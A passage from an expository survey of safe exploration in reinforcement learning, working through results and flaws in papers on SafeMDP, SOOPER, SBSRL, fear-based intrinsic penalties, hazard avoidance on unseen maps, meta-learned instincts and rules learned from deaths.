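Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety limit at 25°, which allowed a climb of at most 47 cm per one-metre step. The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a crater in one corner of the map and a hill too steep to climb in another. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until the rover attempted an unsafe action.

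| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| SafeMDP without expanders | safe, but explored only a small part |
| slope limit without the return rule | soon got stuck |
| return rule without the slope limit | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| random exploration | attempted an unsafe action after a while |

The return rule was essential here because the safety value measured only how steeply the rover would have to climb. Going down counted as safe at any angle, so the slope limit alone would have let the rover drive into the crater.

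The theorem does not cover this run. It sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how rough the safety function can be and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide. Even with $\gamma_t = 1$ and $\delta$ at 5%, $\beta$ is about 238,000 after 525 measurements, and the interval extends 488 standard deviations in each direction. In the worked example, the lower bound would be about −161, and the rover would not move. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 to show that less cautious settings could also be safe in practice. At that setting, a state whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, even if the model is right.

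The kernel also had to be tuned to get both safety and good exploration, because one-metre squares are coarse. A real rover would need kernel settings derived from maps of similar terrain before it set off.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an earlier Mars simulation that also required the rover to be able to return. At a safety level of 0.98, the rover covered more ground than one exploring without restrictions, which promptly got stuck in a crater. Caution can therefore increase exploration, though planning each step took about 3.6 times as long.

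### The cliff edge

Suppose the unmeasured square in the worked example lies beyond the edge of a cliff, and its true value is −10. The measured squares are on the flat plateau, so the readings are still 1.2 and 0.8, the lower bound is still 0.52, and the rover drives off the cliff. According to the model, a value of −10 was 33 standard deviations below the estimate. The readings could not have increased the model's uncertainty, because the variance depends only on the positions of the measurements, not their values.

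The kernel that Turchetta and colleagues used for Mars builds in a similar assumption about heights. Before the rover has measured anything, the kernel's settings imply that the heights of neighbouring squares typically differ by about 0.9 m. The probability of a 5 m drop between two given neighbours is then about one in 100 million, which is much too low for ground with cliffs.

The designer could instead assume that safety can change very fast. The theoretical version of SafeMDP clears a new state $s$ if some cleared state $s'$, with lower bound $l(s')$, satisfies

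$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

where $L$ is the greatest possible change in safety per metre. This is the Lipschitz condition again, used to infer safety from a safe state instead of danger from a hazard. At the cliff, safety falls from 1.2 to −10 within a metre, so $L$ must be at least 11.2. A lower bound of 1.2 then clears only the next 11 cm, and a rover that moves in one-metre steps never leaves its starting area. With a smaller $L$ it can explore, but it can also fall.

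Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety without prior knowledge if the safety function is discontinuous. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues offer a guarantee for agents that do not know in advance where their actions lead, and it holds with certainty instead of high probability. Their guarantee also relies on Lipschitz continuity, so a wrong Lipschitz constant would invalidate it.

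PI-SRL would make the same kind of mistake. If the baseline once drove along the edge, less than $\theta$ from it, the stored cases cover a strip of empty air beyond the edge, and PI-SRL would assign that strip a risk of 0. An algorithm that starts from known hazards, as RMS does, would tend to make the opposite mistake. After one fall, it would rate the firm ground next to the edge as risky because it is close to where the agent fell. If the only path runs along the edge, the agent may not take it.

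A different description of the state can remove the problem. Two points on either side of the edge are 10 cm apart on a map, but they may be 50 m apart if the state includes the depth of the ground below. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could measure heights from a distance, with an error of about 2 cm at 20 m. Their model treated the height of each square as independent of its neighbours, so it did not predict from the flat ground of the plateau that the next square would also be flat. Including depth works for cliffs because the designer knows that depth matters and can supply a sensor for it.

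### Larger problems and real robots

SafeMDP needs a finite set of states and a known map of where actions lead. Two 2026 papers from ETH Zurich, both co-authored by Krause, extend this line of work to robots with continuous states and unknown dynamics. The designer supplies a cost function that specifies how harmful each state and action is, but the agent has to learn how its actions change its state. The agent uses similarity to predict an action's effect from those of similar actions in similar states, rather than to estimate danger directly. It then uses the cost function to check whether the predicted result is harmful.

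*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called SOOPER. Like PI-SRL, it falls back on a cautious policy, but it does so when the predicted cost is too high, not when the state is too far from stored ones. Each episode has a cost budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took that action and then switched to the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty for every step where the model's prediction is uncertain. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the estimate for the next action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 7, the total exceeds the budget and the cautious policy takes over.

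The agent practises inside its learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. A practice episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid these takeovers wherever it can do better safely. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was substantially safer than other leading methods and performed better on two sets of simulated tasks, RWRL and SafetyGym. They also validated it on a physical system.

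Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like SOOPER can be too cautious and that their rewards for exploring need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples several models of the dynamics that fit the data and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost stays within the budget in every model. If five models predict costs of 3, 4, 4, 6 and 11 for a policy and the budget is 10, the agent must change the policy. As the agent collects data, the models' predictions converge and it can try more policies.

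To guarantee safety, at least one of the sampled models must be close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples,

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits the error of the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 1$ and $\delta$ at 5%, three state variables require about 24,000 samples. Twelve, as in the helicopter task, require about 13 quadrillion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, and they report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on a real robot. For larger problems they replace the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, but their proof covers only the Gaussian process.

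Their proof also does not require harm to vary smoothly, because it assumes that every movement contains some Gaussian noise. Suppose a robot's movements are off by about 10 cm (one standard deviation). If it aims for a point 30 cm from a cliff edge, it goes over 0.1% of the time. At 10 cm it goes over 16% of the time, and at the edge itself 50%. The risk therefore rises gradually as the target gets closer to the edge, even though the drop is sudden. But the proof still requires smooth dynamics, and a robot moves quite differently once it is in the air.

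In both papers, safety means that the expected cost of an episode stays within the budget. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, a budget of 0.05 in SBSRL allows a fall in one episode out of twenty. A robot that used the whole budget would have a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 episodes without falling. If a fall would destroy the robot, the designer has to divide the acceptable risk among all the episodes, so a total risk of 5% over 100 episodes leaves a budget of about 0.0005 for each.

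Both algorithms also need a lot of prior knowledge. SOOPER requires a policy that stays within the budget under every initially plausible model, and known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change. SBSRL requires an initial model, a bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe with some margin under every model within that bound. Vignola and colleagues consider safe exploration generally ill-posed without such knowledge, because there would be no way to show that any policy is safe. The initial model can come from a simulator or earlier data, but someone still has to judge how wrong it might be. If the real floor is more slippery than the stated bound allows, the starting policy may already be unsafe.

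## A fear penalty learned from a few examples of danger

Without a good initial model or a safe starting policy, people may still be able to show the agent a few examples of danger before it acts. Sanchez, Sahin and Heard tried this in *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their agent receives a penalty whenever its situation resembles the examples, regardless of the reward the environment gives.

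Most fear penalties still come from the agent's own damage. Lipton and colleagues trained theirs on the agent's catastrophes, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that stores the unsafe states it has visited and receives an extra penalty in states that resemble them. The agent in the 2024 study gets its examples from someone else, as a child learns from a parent's reaction to a snake.

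### Examples from an empty room

Sanchez and his co-authors worked with MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal. They collected views from a plain empty room and sorted them into two classes, "avoid" and "other". They trained a memory-augmented neural network on these views. This type of network writes to and reads from a separate memory, so it can learn from a few examples, too few for an ordinary network.

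The network compresses the agent's current view into a list of numbers, $x$, and compares it with each stored list, $m$, by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,m) = \frac{x \cdot m}{\|x\|\,\|m\|}.$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The penalty increases with similarity to the "avoid" examples. With the office robot's two features, the white socket (1, 1) again has the same cosine similarity, 0.71, to the harmless blank plate (0, 1) as to the brass socket (1, 0). The network therefore has to learn features that distinguish the plate from the sockets.

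The agent then trained with PPO for 20,000 steps in each of four new environments, three with lava and one with moving obstacles. The researchers retrained the memory network for every run, and its accuracy on the examples varied widely. The table shows which accuracies led the agent to avoid the hazards in three of the environments.

| Environment | Agent avoided similar states | Penalty did not transfer |
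|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Obstacles | 68% to 95% | 100% |
| LavaCrossing | 72% | 80%, 100% |
| DistShift | 54%, 77% | 90% |

In Dynamic Obstacles and LavaCrossing, the penalty failed to transfer when the network had sorted the examples perfectly. Sanchez and his co-authors explain that such a network had learned features specific to the empty room. Suppose every photograph of a socket comes from a corridor with blue wallpaper and every safe photograph comes from somewhere else. A network can sort these photographs perfectly by the wallpaper, but it will then miss a socket in the kitchen.

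However, one run with 100% accuracy did produce avoidance in the fourth environment, LavaGap, so perfect accuracy did not always prevent transfer. Low accuracy is not a sign of a useful penalty either. If the two classes are equally large, 54% is barely better than chance, so the penalty in that run may have had little to do with the examples. The researchers' comments on the run suggest that the agent was reducing its penalty without having reached the goal. Each accuracy also comes from a single run, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern.

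The examples came from an empty room with no lava or moving obstacles, so they could not show the agent either hazard. The researchers chose to label them "avoid". The experiment therefore tested whether a fear the researchers had given the agent would carry over to places that looked somewhat different, and in some runs it did. The researchers did not count how often agents with and without the penalty entered lava, so the results don't show whether the penalty reduced harmful visits.

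### A street that gives no warning

Alexander Ororbia joined the three researchers for *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* in 2025. They moved to Sidewalk, a three-dimensional task in which an agent must walk along a pavement to an object without stepping into the street. According to Farama Foundation's *Sidewalk*, the task's official description, the agent sees a small colour image and can turn left, turn right or move forward. If it reaches the object, it receives a reward of

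$$1 - 0.2 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}},$$

which is always between 0.8 and 1. Stepping into the street ends the episode with no penalty. Running out of time also gives 0, as Farama Foundation's *Design and Customization* explains. Until the agent finds the object, it therefore gets the same reward whether it dies on the third step or survives all 150.

The team made 38 examples of danger and 38 of safety. For each example of danger, they started the agent in a safe place and had it approach the street within three actions. For each example of safety, they started it in a random place and had it take three actions in any direction except towards the street. The memory network compared the agent's last three images with these sequences, because three images show whether the agent is walking towards the street or has just backed away from it, which a single image may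 not.

For comparison, the team also trained the 2024 type of network on only the last image of each sequence. That image faced the street in the dangerous class and away from it in the safe class.

The three-step version also had a *fear threshold*, $\theta$. The network estimates the probability $p$ that the recent images belong to the dangerous class, and the agent pays only if this probability is high enough:

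$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} v\,p & \text{if } p > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$v$ sets the size of the penalty. If $v$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the agent receives a penalty of 0.7 for a probability of 0.7 and no penalty for a probability of 0.5. With a low threshold, the agent receives a penalty even when a situation only vaguely resembles the examples, whereas a high threshold limits the penalty to close copies. The team compared the low threshold with generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may treat irrelevant features of a situation as signs of danger.

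They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged over five runs. Their full results were as follows:

| Method | Episode length (maximum 150) | Fear reward per episode | Task reward per episode | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | 0 | no figure |
| single-image penalty | 60.8 ± 18.5 | −29.6 ± 9.1 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.028 |
| three steps, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | −6.2 ± 1.3 | 0.001 ± 0.002 | 0.057 |
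| three steps, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | −3.6 ± 3.8 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.026 |
| three steps, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | −9.5 ± 4.5 | 0.001 ± 0.003 | 0.082 |
| earlier method with ready-made optimal policies | not applicable | not applicable | 0.769 ± 0.060 | 0.820 |

### Why a constant penalty makes early death pay

The single-image penalty was meant to keep the agent out of the street, but it cut the average episode length almost in half. The team thinks this happened because the network never gave a probability of exactly zero, so the agent was penalized at every step, wherever it went. That gives the agent an incentive to die early, because dying is the quickest way to end the penalties.

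The agent lost 29.6 points over 60.8 steps, or about 0.49 per step. At that rate, it would lose 73 points by surviving all 150 steps, but only 4.9 by dying after ten. An agent that reaches the object in 40 steps earns 0.95 but loses 19.5 on the way, so it still does worse than one that walks straight into the street. The same incentive makes agents with only negative rewards seek death in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

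A threshold helps because it removes the penalty from some places. At the middle threshold, the agent's penalty was less than 0.03 per step. The agent can avoid the penalty by staying where nothing resembles the approach to the street. It then no longer does better by dying, but the two outcomes are only equal, because a step without a penalty and death are both worth 0. Once the agent is facing the street, stepping off the kerb may even incur a smaller total penalty than turning round, if turning round takes more penalised steps.

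A reward for safety avoids this problem. Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, used Sidewalk six years earlier and also showed the agent a demonstrator that went into the street. Instead of a penalty, their agent received a bonus of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\hat N(x)}}$$

for each image $x$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and $\hat N(x)$ estimates how often the demonstrator had seen something similar. An image with a count of 100 earns a tenth as much as one with a count of 1. Dying ends the bonus, so this agent loses something by stepping into the street. A large bonus could create the opposite problem, because the agent might collect it indefinitely instead of looking for the object.

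Another solution is to make the penalty for death larger than any total fear penalty. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives a penalty large enough that every trajectory ending in a safety violation scores lower than every safe one. In Sidewalk with the single-image fear penalty, a penalty of more than 73 points for entering the street would have made survival the better option, ignoring discounting. But the software would then have to recognise each death and apply the penalty, and Sidewalk was chosen because death gives no such signal.

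### Longer episodes and fewer deaths

The task rewards don't support the abstract's claim that the agent can solve environments in which death gives no feedback. If reaching the object gives a reward of at least 0.8, an average reward of 0.001 corresponds to about five or six successes in 5,000 episodes. The method with ready-made optimal policies averaged 0.769, which shows how much of the task remained unsolved, although that method had far more help and the team treated it as an upper limit rather than a competitor.

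The evidence that agents avoided danger is that their episodes lasted longer. Agents with the middle threshold survived about 20 steps longer than agents without fear, a large difference relative to the variation between runs. But the team did not publish the number of deaths, and the average length gives only a loose bound on it. A death shortens an episode by at most 149 steps, so the middle threshold's average of 135.4 means that at least 10% of episodes ended early, nearly all of them in the street. Without fear, the minimum is 23%. If deaths happened halfway through on average, the rates would be 19% and 47%. However, an agent that died on step 135 of every episode would have the same average as the middle threshold.

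The effect of the threshold is also unclear. According to the text, the low threshold generally gave the longest episodes, but in the table the middle threshold did. Elsewhere, the team say the low-threshold agent had shorter episodes because it consistently found the object. Five or six successes in 5,000 episodes would shorten the average by less than a fifth of a step, but the gap is 6.7 steps. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, that gap is about one standard error, so five runs are too few to tell which threshold gives longer episodes.

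At the high threshold, episodes were seven steps shorter than without fear. This may be chance too, but the team attribute it to riskier behaviour, because only close copies of the examples are now penalised. That would explain episodes as short as those of the agent without fear, but not shorter ones. It also doesn't explain why the agent was penalised more than at the other two thresholds, since raising the threshold can only remove penalties when the network and the walk stay the same.

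The published pseudocode suggests another possibility. It contains no threshold and multiplies the danger probability by β, the symbol that the results table uses for the threshold. If the program worked this way, the penalty for the same behaviour would be almost four times as large at β = 0.95 as at β = 0.25, which would make early death more attractive. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

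The comparison between single images and three-step sequences is also flawed, because only the sequence version had a threshold. The per-step penalty alone explains the short episodes. To test whether sequences help, the team would have had to give both versions a threshold or neither.

They also wrote that PPO alone cannot solve Sidewalk, because it receives no information about death. Venuto and colleagues had reported that PPO with an image-processing network could solve their MiniWorld tasks, which included Sidewalk. An agent that finds the object often enough learns indirectly that the street is bad, because dying means losing that reward. The 2025 baseline never found the object in about 115,000 steps per run, which may be due more to too little training or exploration than to the lack of a fear signal. A better learner can also improve results on such tasks without a fear signal. Clark,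 Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, added a memory of earlier images to a fast variant of Q-learning and reported better results on MiniWorld, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

The numbers better support the team's more modest conclusion that a penalty learned from a few examples can deter an agent from an undesired behaviour. The middle threshold probably kept the agent out of the street for longer. The comparison with anxiety holds only if the low threshold produced the most cautious agent, and the table doesn't support that.

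### The same street with 26 examples

The same four researchers repeated the Sidewalk experiment a year later in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). They used 26 examples and measured only the last 200 of 1,000 episodes, when the agent had had time to learn. They also stated the formula for the threshold and added statistical tests. They tested each threshold with the fear penalty alone and with the task reward added.

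| Method | Episode length, fear alone | Episode length, fear and task reward |
|---|---|---|
| threshold 0.25 | 130.6 ± 13.5 | 126.4 ± 14.9 |
| threshold 0.60 | 140.0 ± 11.2 | 142.2 ± 7.7 |
| threshold 0.95 | 100.2 ± 50.3 | 133.8 ± 12.5 |

PPO without a fear penalty averaged 116.9 steps, almost the same as in 2025, and the single-image penalty averaged only 44.3. The team now called a fear penalty without a threshold "actively harmful". The middle threshold again gave the longest episodes, and its advantage over plain PPO was statistically significant in both versions. This makes the 2025 result for that threshold more credible. The advantage was not significant at the low threshold with the task reward added.

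The task reward was close to zero throughout, so the two columns are nearly repeats of the same experiment, yet they differ by 34 steps at a threshold of 0.95. One or two of the five runs at this setting failed badly while the others did well, so the average depends mostly on how many runs happened to fail. A designer whose robot can be destroyed would care more about the bad runs than about the average.

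The team also dropped the claim of a solution, writing that the agent does not solve the environment but survives longer and occasionally reaches the goal by chance. Even in the best condition, at least 5% of the last 200 episodes must have ended early.

Their explanation of the thresholds is still puzzling. The network should activate more often at a lower threshold, since every probability above 0.95 is also above 0.25. Yet they suggest that it activates too rarely at 0.25 to guide the agent, and that at 0.95 it initially activates on nearly every image. The single-image comparison had another disadvantage this time, because its images were shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels in black and white, while the three-step version received colour.

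They also tried the method on CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. They changed the game so that touching the grass ended the episode without a penalty, and limited the car's view. Some agents learned from examples of driving onto the grass. Others learned from examples of driving in the centre of the lane, and were rewarded for driving that resembled them.

| Examples | Episode length | Task reward | Task reward plus fear or approach reward |
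|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.3 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| driving onto the grass | 18.4 to 24.8 | 1.92 to 2.83 | −3.66 to −0.70 |
| driving in the centre | 81.3 to 88.5 | 1.36 to 2.05 | 40.94 to 48.17 |

The ranges cover three thresholds. The fear penalty for grass made the car leave the road sooner. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that avoidance is the wrong thing to learn when a task requires the agent to stay close to something. But the shorter episodes could also be explained by the penalty on every step. With the fear penalty, the average episode had a negative total at every threshold, so a car that crashed at once would have scored better. Episodes were shortest at the threshold where the penalty per step was largest.

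The reward for driving in the centre had the opposite effect, because every extra second on the road added to it. The car survived more than twice as long but collected less than half of the task reward. In this game, the agent survived longer when it was shown what was safe than when it was shown what was dangerous.

### Who paid for the examples

In Sidewalk, somebody had to take the simulated agent to the edge of the street 38 times. The examples only required an approach, so the agent need not have died each time. With a real robot, an operator could walk it towards a road and stop it in time, or record the approach with a hand-held camera. This takes little effort as long as people already know that the street is dangerous and can recognise the approach to it. The method passes on their knowledge, so it offers no protection from a hazard that nobody has thought to show the agent.

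Examples of danger can be harder to get from demonstrators. Venuto and colleagues trained separate agents to seek out danger, rewarding them for entering lava in the grid worlds and for going into the street in Sidewalk. For one method, they then sampled 100 demonstrator trajectories in the grid worlds. This spared the learner some exploration, but only because another agent had learned by trial and error how to reach the hazard. With real hardware, each visit by the demonstrator might destroy a robot.

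The examples also have to be correct. The team had the agent trust its demonstrator completely, as a young child trusts a parent, and left unreliable demonstrators for later work. In 2026 they froze the memory network before training the agent, which keeps the agent from forgetting the lesson but also from unlearning it. If someone had included a harmless driveway among the dangerous streets, the penalty would remain however often the agent crossed it safely. The team expect the task reward to outweigh a mistaken fear eventually, if the reward is larger than the penalty and the agent actually collects it.

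Most of the harm came after the examples had been collected. With the middle threshold in 2025, at least 98 of the 1,000 episodes in an average run ended early, more than twice the number of approaches needed for the examples. Both the 2025 and 2026 papers present the method as a step towards agents with only one life. But a penalty has no effect until the agent has learned from it, and in the 2025 experiment PPO updated the policy only every 450 steps, or about once every four episodes at the typical length without fear. An agent with one life would have to survive until the next update before the examples could change its behaviour.

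## Whether avoidance carries over to new environments

The fear penalty that Sanchez and his co-authors trained in an empty room carried over to other grids in only some runs. An agent that has often experienced the real harm has better evidence, but it may still not recognise the same hazard in a new place. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this. The agents learned in a simulator, where damage does no real harm, and then had one attempt at each new environment, with no further learning.

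### Lava on unseen maps

The first environments were 5 × 5 grids with walls, one goal and one lava cell. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava, and 0 if it had done neither after 50 steps. Kenton and colleagues counted entering the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. The agent saw the whole map in the easier version, but in the harder one it saw only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and uncovered the rest as it moved.

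Kenton and colleagues trained DQNs on up to 1,000 maps and tested them on others of the same kind. Only the layout was new, since lava looked the same and did the same harm on every map. In a workshop version of the paper, they reported that an ordinary DQN that played almost perfectly on 1,000 training maps did not reliably avoid lava on new ones. They published the catastrophe rates only as curves, and the axis for the harder version is marked from 0 to 9%, so the worst rates were around one map in ten. Much lower rates would still be serious for a robot. If a robot moved to a new building every week and had a 3% chance of a catastrophe in each, it would have about a 20% chance of getting through a year without one.

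The network's design probably explains part of this. The network received the image as one long list of pixel values, and its structure did not make it treat lava to the agent's left the same way in the top row as in the bottom row. If all 25 cells are open, there are 80 ways to place the agent and a lava cell next to each other. Ten training maps with one lava cell each can include at most 40 of them.

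More practice on the same maps would not close this gap. Every DQN trained for a million episodes regardless of how many maps it had, so the agents with more maps had more variety but no more practice. Kenton and colleagues cite a study by Chiyuan Zhang, Oriol Vinyals and others that found perfect generalisation was possible in similar grids with 10,000 training environments.

### Averaging and blocking

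Kenton and colleagues tried several remedies, including training nine DQNs from different random starting weights and averaging their values. Suppose eight of them value a step into the lava at −0.8 and the ninth, by mistake, at +0.9, while a safe step is worth 0.3. An agent using only the ninth network would enter the lava. The average value for the lava is −0.61, so an agent using the average takes the safe step. Averaging works as long as the networks make different mistakes. If all nine have learned the same misleading cue, the average will be wrong too.

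Another remedy was a blocker, a separate network that learns to predict whether an action in a given state leads straight into the lava. It trains on the DQN's stored states and actions, each labeled by whether a catastrophe followed. On a new map, the blocker checks the DQN's preferred action, and if the predicted danger is above a threshold, it checks the next best one. If no action passes, the episode ends.

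Most of these methods caused fewer catastrophes than the ordinary DQN, even with very few training maps, but catastrophes still occurred. With more than 100 training maps, the DQN with a blocker solved fewer new maps than the DQN alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker stopped harmless moves, which would be over-generalisation. OATML, their research group at Oxford, wrote in a post that the modifications did not reduce the share of maps solved, but the paper's account of the blocker contradicts this.

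These figures exclude the harm done in training, which the researchers did not count. If only one training episode in a hundred ended in the lava, each DQN would have entered it 10,000 times, and a group of nine would have entered it 90,000 times. The blocker needed no extra visits because it reused the DQN's record.

### Jumps that end in lava

The second environment was CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels in which the agent moves from left to right to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). On new levels, they combined the five agents by majority vote or by averaging their preferences. Neither method reduced catastrophes significantly, although both helped slightly with ten training levels.

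In the grids, lava harms the agent one step after the wrong action. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in the air. OATML suggests that combining agents may make such jumps more dangerous, because the group can follow one member's plan at one step and another's at the next. The rewards may also have contributed, because the agent received −5 both for falling into lava and for running out of time. Apart from any discounting, they didn't favor running out of time, which the researchers considered the acceptable failure.

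Kenton and colleagues then asked whether the agents' uncertainty could at least give warning, so that the agent could call a person for help. They used the score

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five agents' value estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. For agents with ten training levels, including the disagreement $\sigma$ made it easier to predict a catastrophe at the next step. It helped less when the task was to predict one within ten steps, and less when the agents had trained on more levels.

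The warning is therefore most reliable one step before the agent lands in lava, when the agent is already in the air and a person with the same controls couldn't save it. False alarms would also be common. If one step in 1,000 comes just before a fall, a warning that catches 90% of falls and goes off at 5% of the other steps would produce about 55 false alarms for every fall it caught.

### An instinct that does not change

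Rats avoid a compound in the urine of carnivores without having to learn that it signals danger. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, tried to give an agent something similar. Their agent has a policy network, which learns during the agent's lifetime, and an instinct network, which does not. Both see the same state. The policy proposes a movement $a_p$, and the instinct network outputs its own movement $a_i$ and a number $s$ between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. The agent then moves by

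$$a = s\,a_p + (1-s)\,a_i .$$

Suppose the policy proposes a step of 0.08 to the right, towards a hazard. If the instinct network outputs $s = 0.25$ and a step of 0.1 to the left, the agent's movement is 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.1 = −0.055, which is 0.055 to the left, away from the hazard.

The instinct network develops through simulated evolution. The program creates 480 agents and gives each one four goals in turn. For each goal, an agent explores for 2,000 steps and updates its policy once with PPO. Its score depends on how close it then gets to the goal, with a penalty of 10 for every step it spent in a hazard zone while exploring. The best 10% become the parents of the next generation, which inherits their starting weights with small random changes, but not what their policies learned from the PPO updates.

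In the test, agents had to find a hidden goal on a flat area with four hazard zones. Grbic and Risi compared the evolved agents with one that started from random weights, and also tested the evolved agent with parts removed. Distance scores closer to zero are better in the results below.

| Agent | Hazard violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| evolved policy without instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
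| ordinary learning from random weights | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| first agent with its instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| first agent's instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Agents evolved without an instinct network avoided violations just as well but could not consistently reach the goals. The instinct network let the agent explore enough to learn while staying safe. An agent with the evolved instinct and a random policy still had 33 violations, so the instinct network did not provide this safety alone.

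The experiment also kept the hazards in the same places. Grbic and Risi assume that the hazardous states are the same in every task, and the evolved agents faced the same four zones and four goals in the test. The instinct network received the agent's coordinates as well as readings from eight distance sensors, so it could have learned where the zones were without learning to recognise them. The results therefore show that agents can still avoid hazards when the goal changes in a familiar place, which is easier than recognising hazards on a new map.

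One generation of evolution took 480 × 4 × 2,000 = 3.84 million exploration steps, and the paper doesn't report how many of them were in hazard zones. The agent with random weights had 75.9 violations in about 4,000 steps. If the first generation had entered the zones at the same rate, it would have had about 73,000 violations. The finished instinct would have to protect 960 later agents to prevent as many violations as that generation had.

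*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) replaced the two nested learning loops with separate training of the instinct network, which was then transferred from task to task. The paper reports that the agent learned new tasks while avoiding hazards, though the designer had to tune the balance between caution and reward carefully. Another early approach transferred a model instead of an instinct. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), Zhang, Cheung and colleagues trained an agent in varied simulators to predict the effects of its actions and which states are catastrophic, and to estimate its uncertainty about both. In a new environment, the agent planned around possible catastrophes and had fewer failures than strong alternative methods on simulated driving, balancing, running and object handling.

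### Rules learned from deaths

A rule such as "if there is a hole directly above you, don't go up" applies to every hole on every map. In 2023, Nikonova, Xue and Renz, in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, built an agent that derives such rules from its own deaths. It is a DQN that also receives a list of nearby objects with their direction and distance, and it learns as follows:

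1. Whenever an action kills the agent, it stores the action and the list of objects around it.
2. It discards any combination that it has seen fewer than ten times. A program for inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, then finds rules that explain the remaining deaths.
3. If the agent is about to break a rule, it takes a random permitted action instead.
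4. Training also pushes the network towards a corrected version of its own policy, in which forbidden actions have probability zero and the permitted ones share the difference equally.

Nikonova and colleagues trained the agent on one version of a game and then changed the game. In Crossroad, where a player crosses seven lanes of traffic, they altered the cars' speeds and directions in 900 new levels. The agent with rules lost little reward and recovered quickly, while an ordinary DQN and PPO lost a lot on most kinds of change and did not recover within 1,000 episodes. The agent with rules also did better when the researchers moved the holes in Frozen Lake. On new levels of Super Mario Bros, its performance dropped sharply, although it relearned faster than the others.

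The rules avoid the problem of the 80 positions because they don't depend on where a hazard is on the map. But the agent can apply them only if something identifies the hole and its direction, and here the software supplied that information. In an unfamiliar place, identifying the hazard may be the hardest part. Like the blocker, the rules cover only actions that kill the agent immediately, so they would not prevent a bad jump in CoinRun.

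The agent has to die at least ten times to learn each rule. Frozen Lake needs four rules, one for each direction, so learning them takes at least 40 deaths, though the paper doesn't report the total. In the pit example, the agent would learn a rule about pits directly ahead after ten falls, however many pits there were. But when its reward drops below a set level, the agent treats the environment as changed and deletes its record of deaths, because old examples might contradict new ones. It then has to die again to learn new rules, even if the old ones were still correct. Nikonova and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest revising only the rules that no longer hold. A person could also correct the rules, which are stored in a readable text file.

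### Eight safety algorithms and unseen patients

More recent algorithms have not closed the gap that Kenton and colleagues found. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes, using eight algorithms designed to limit harm. Each policy learned from one patient and was then tested on others. The main measure was the share of time blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

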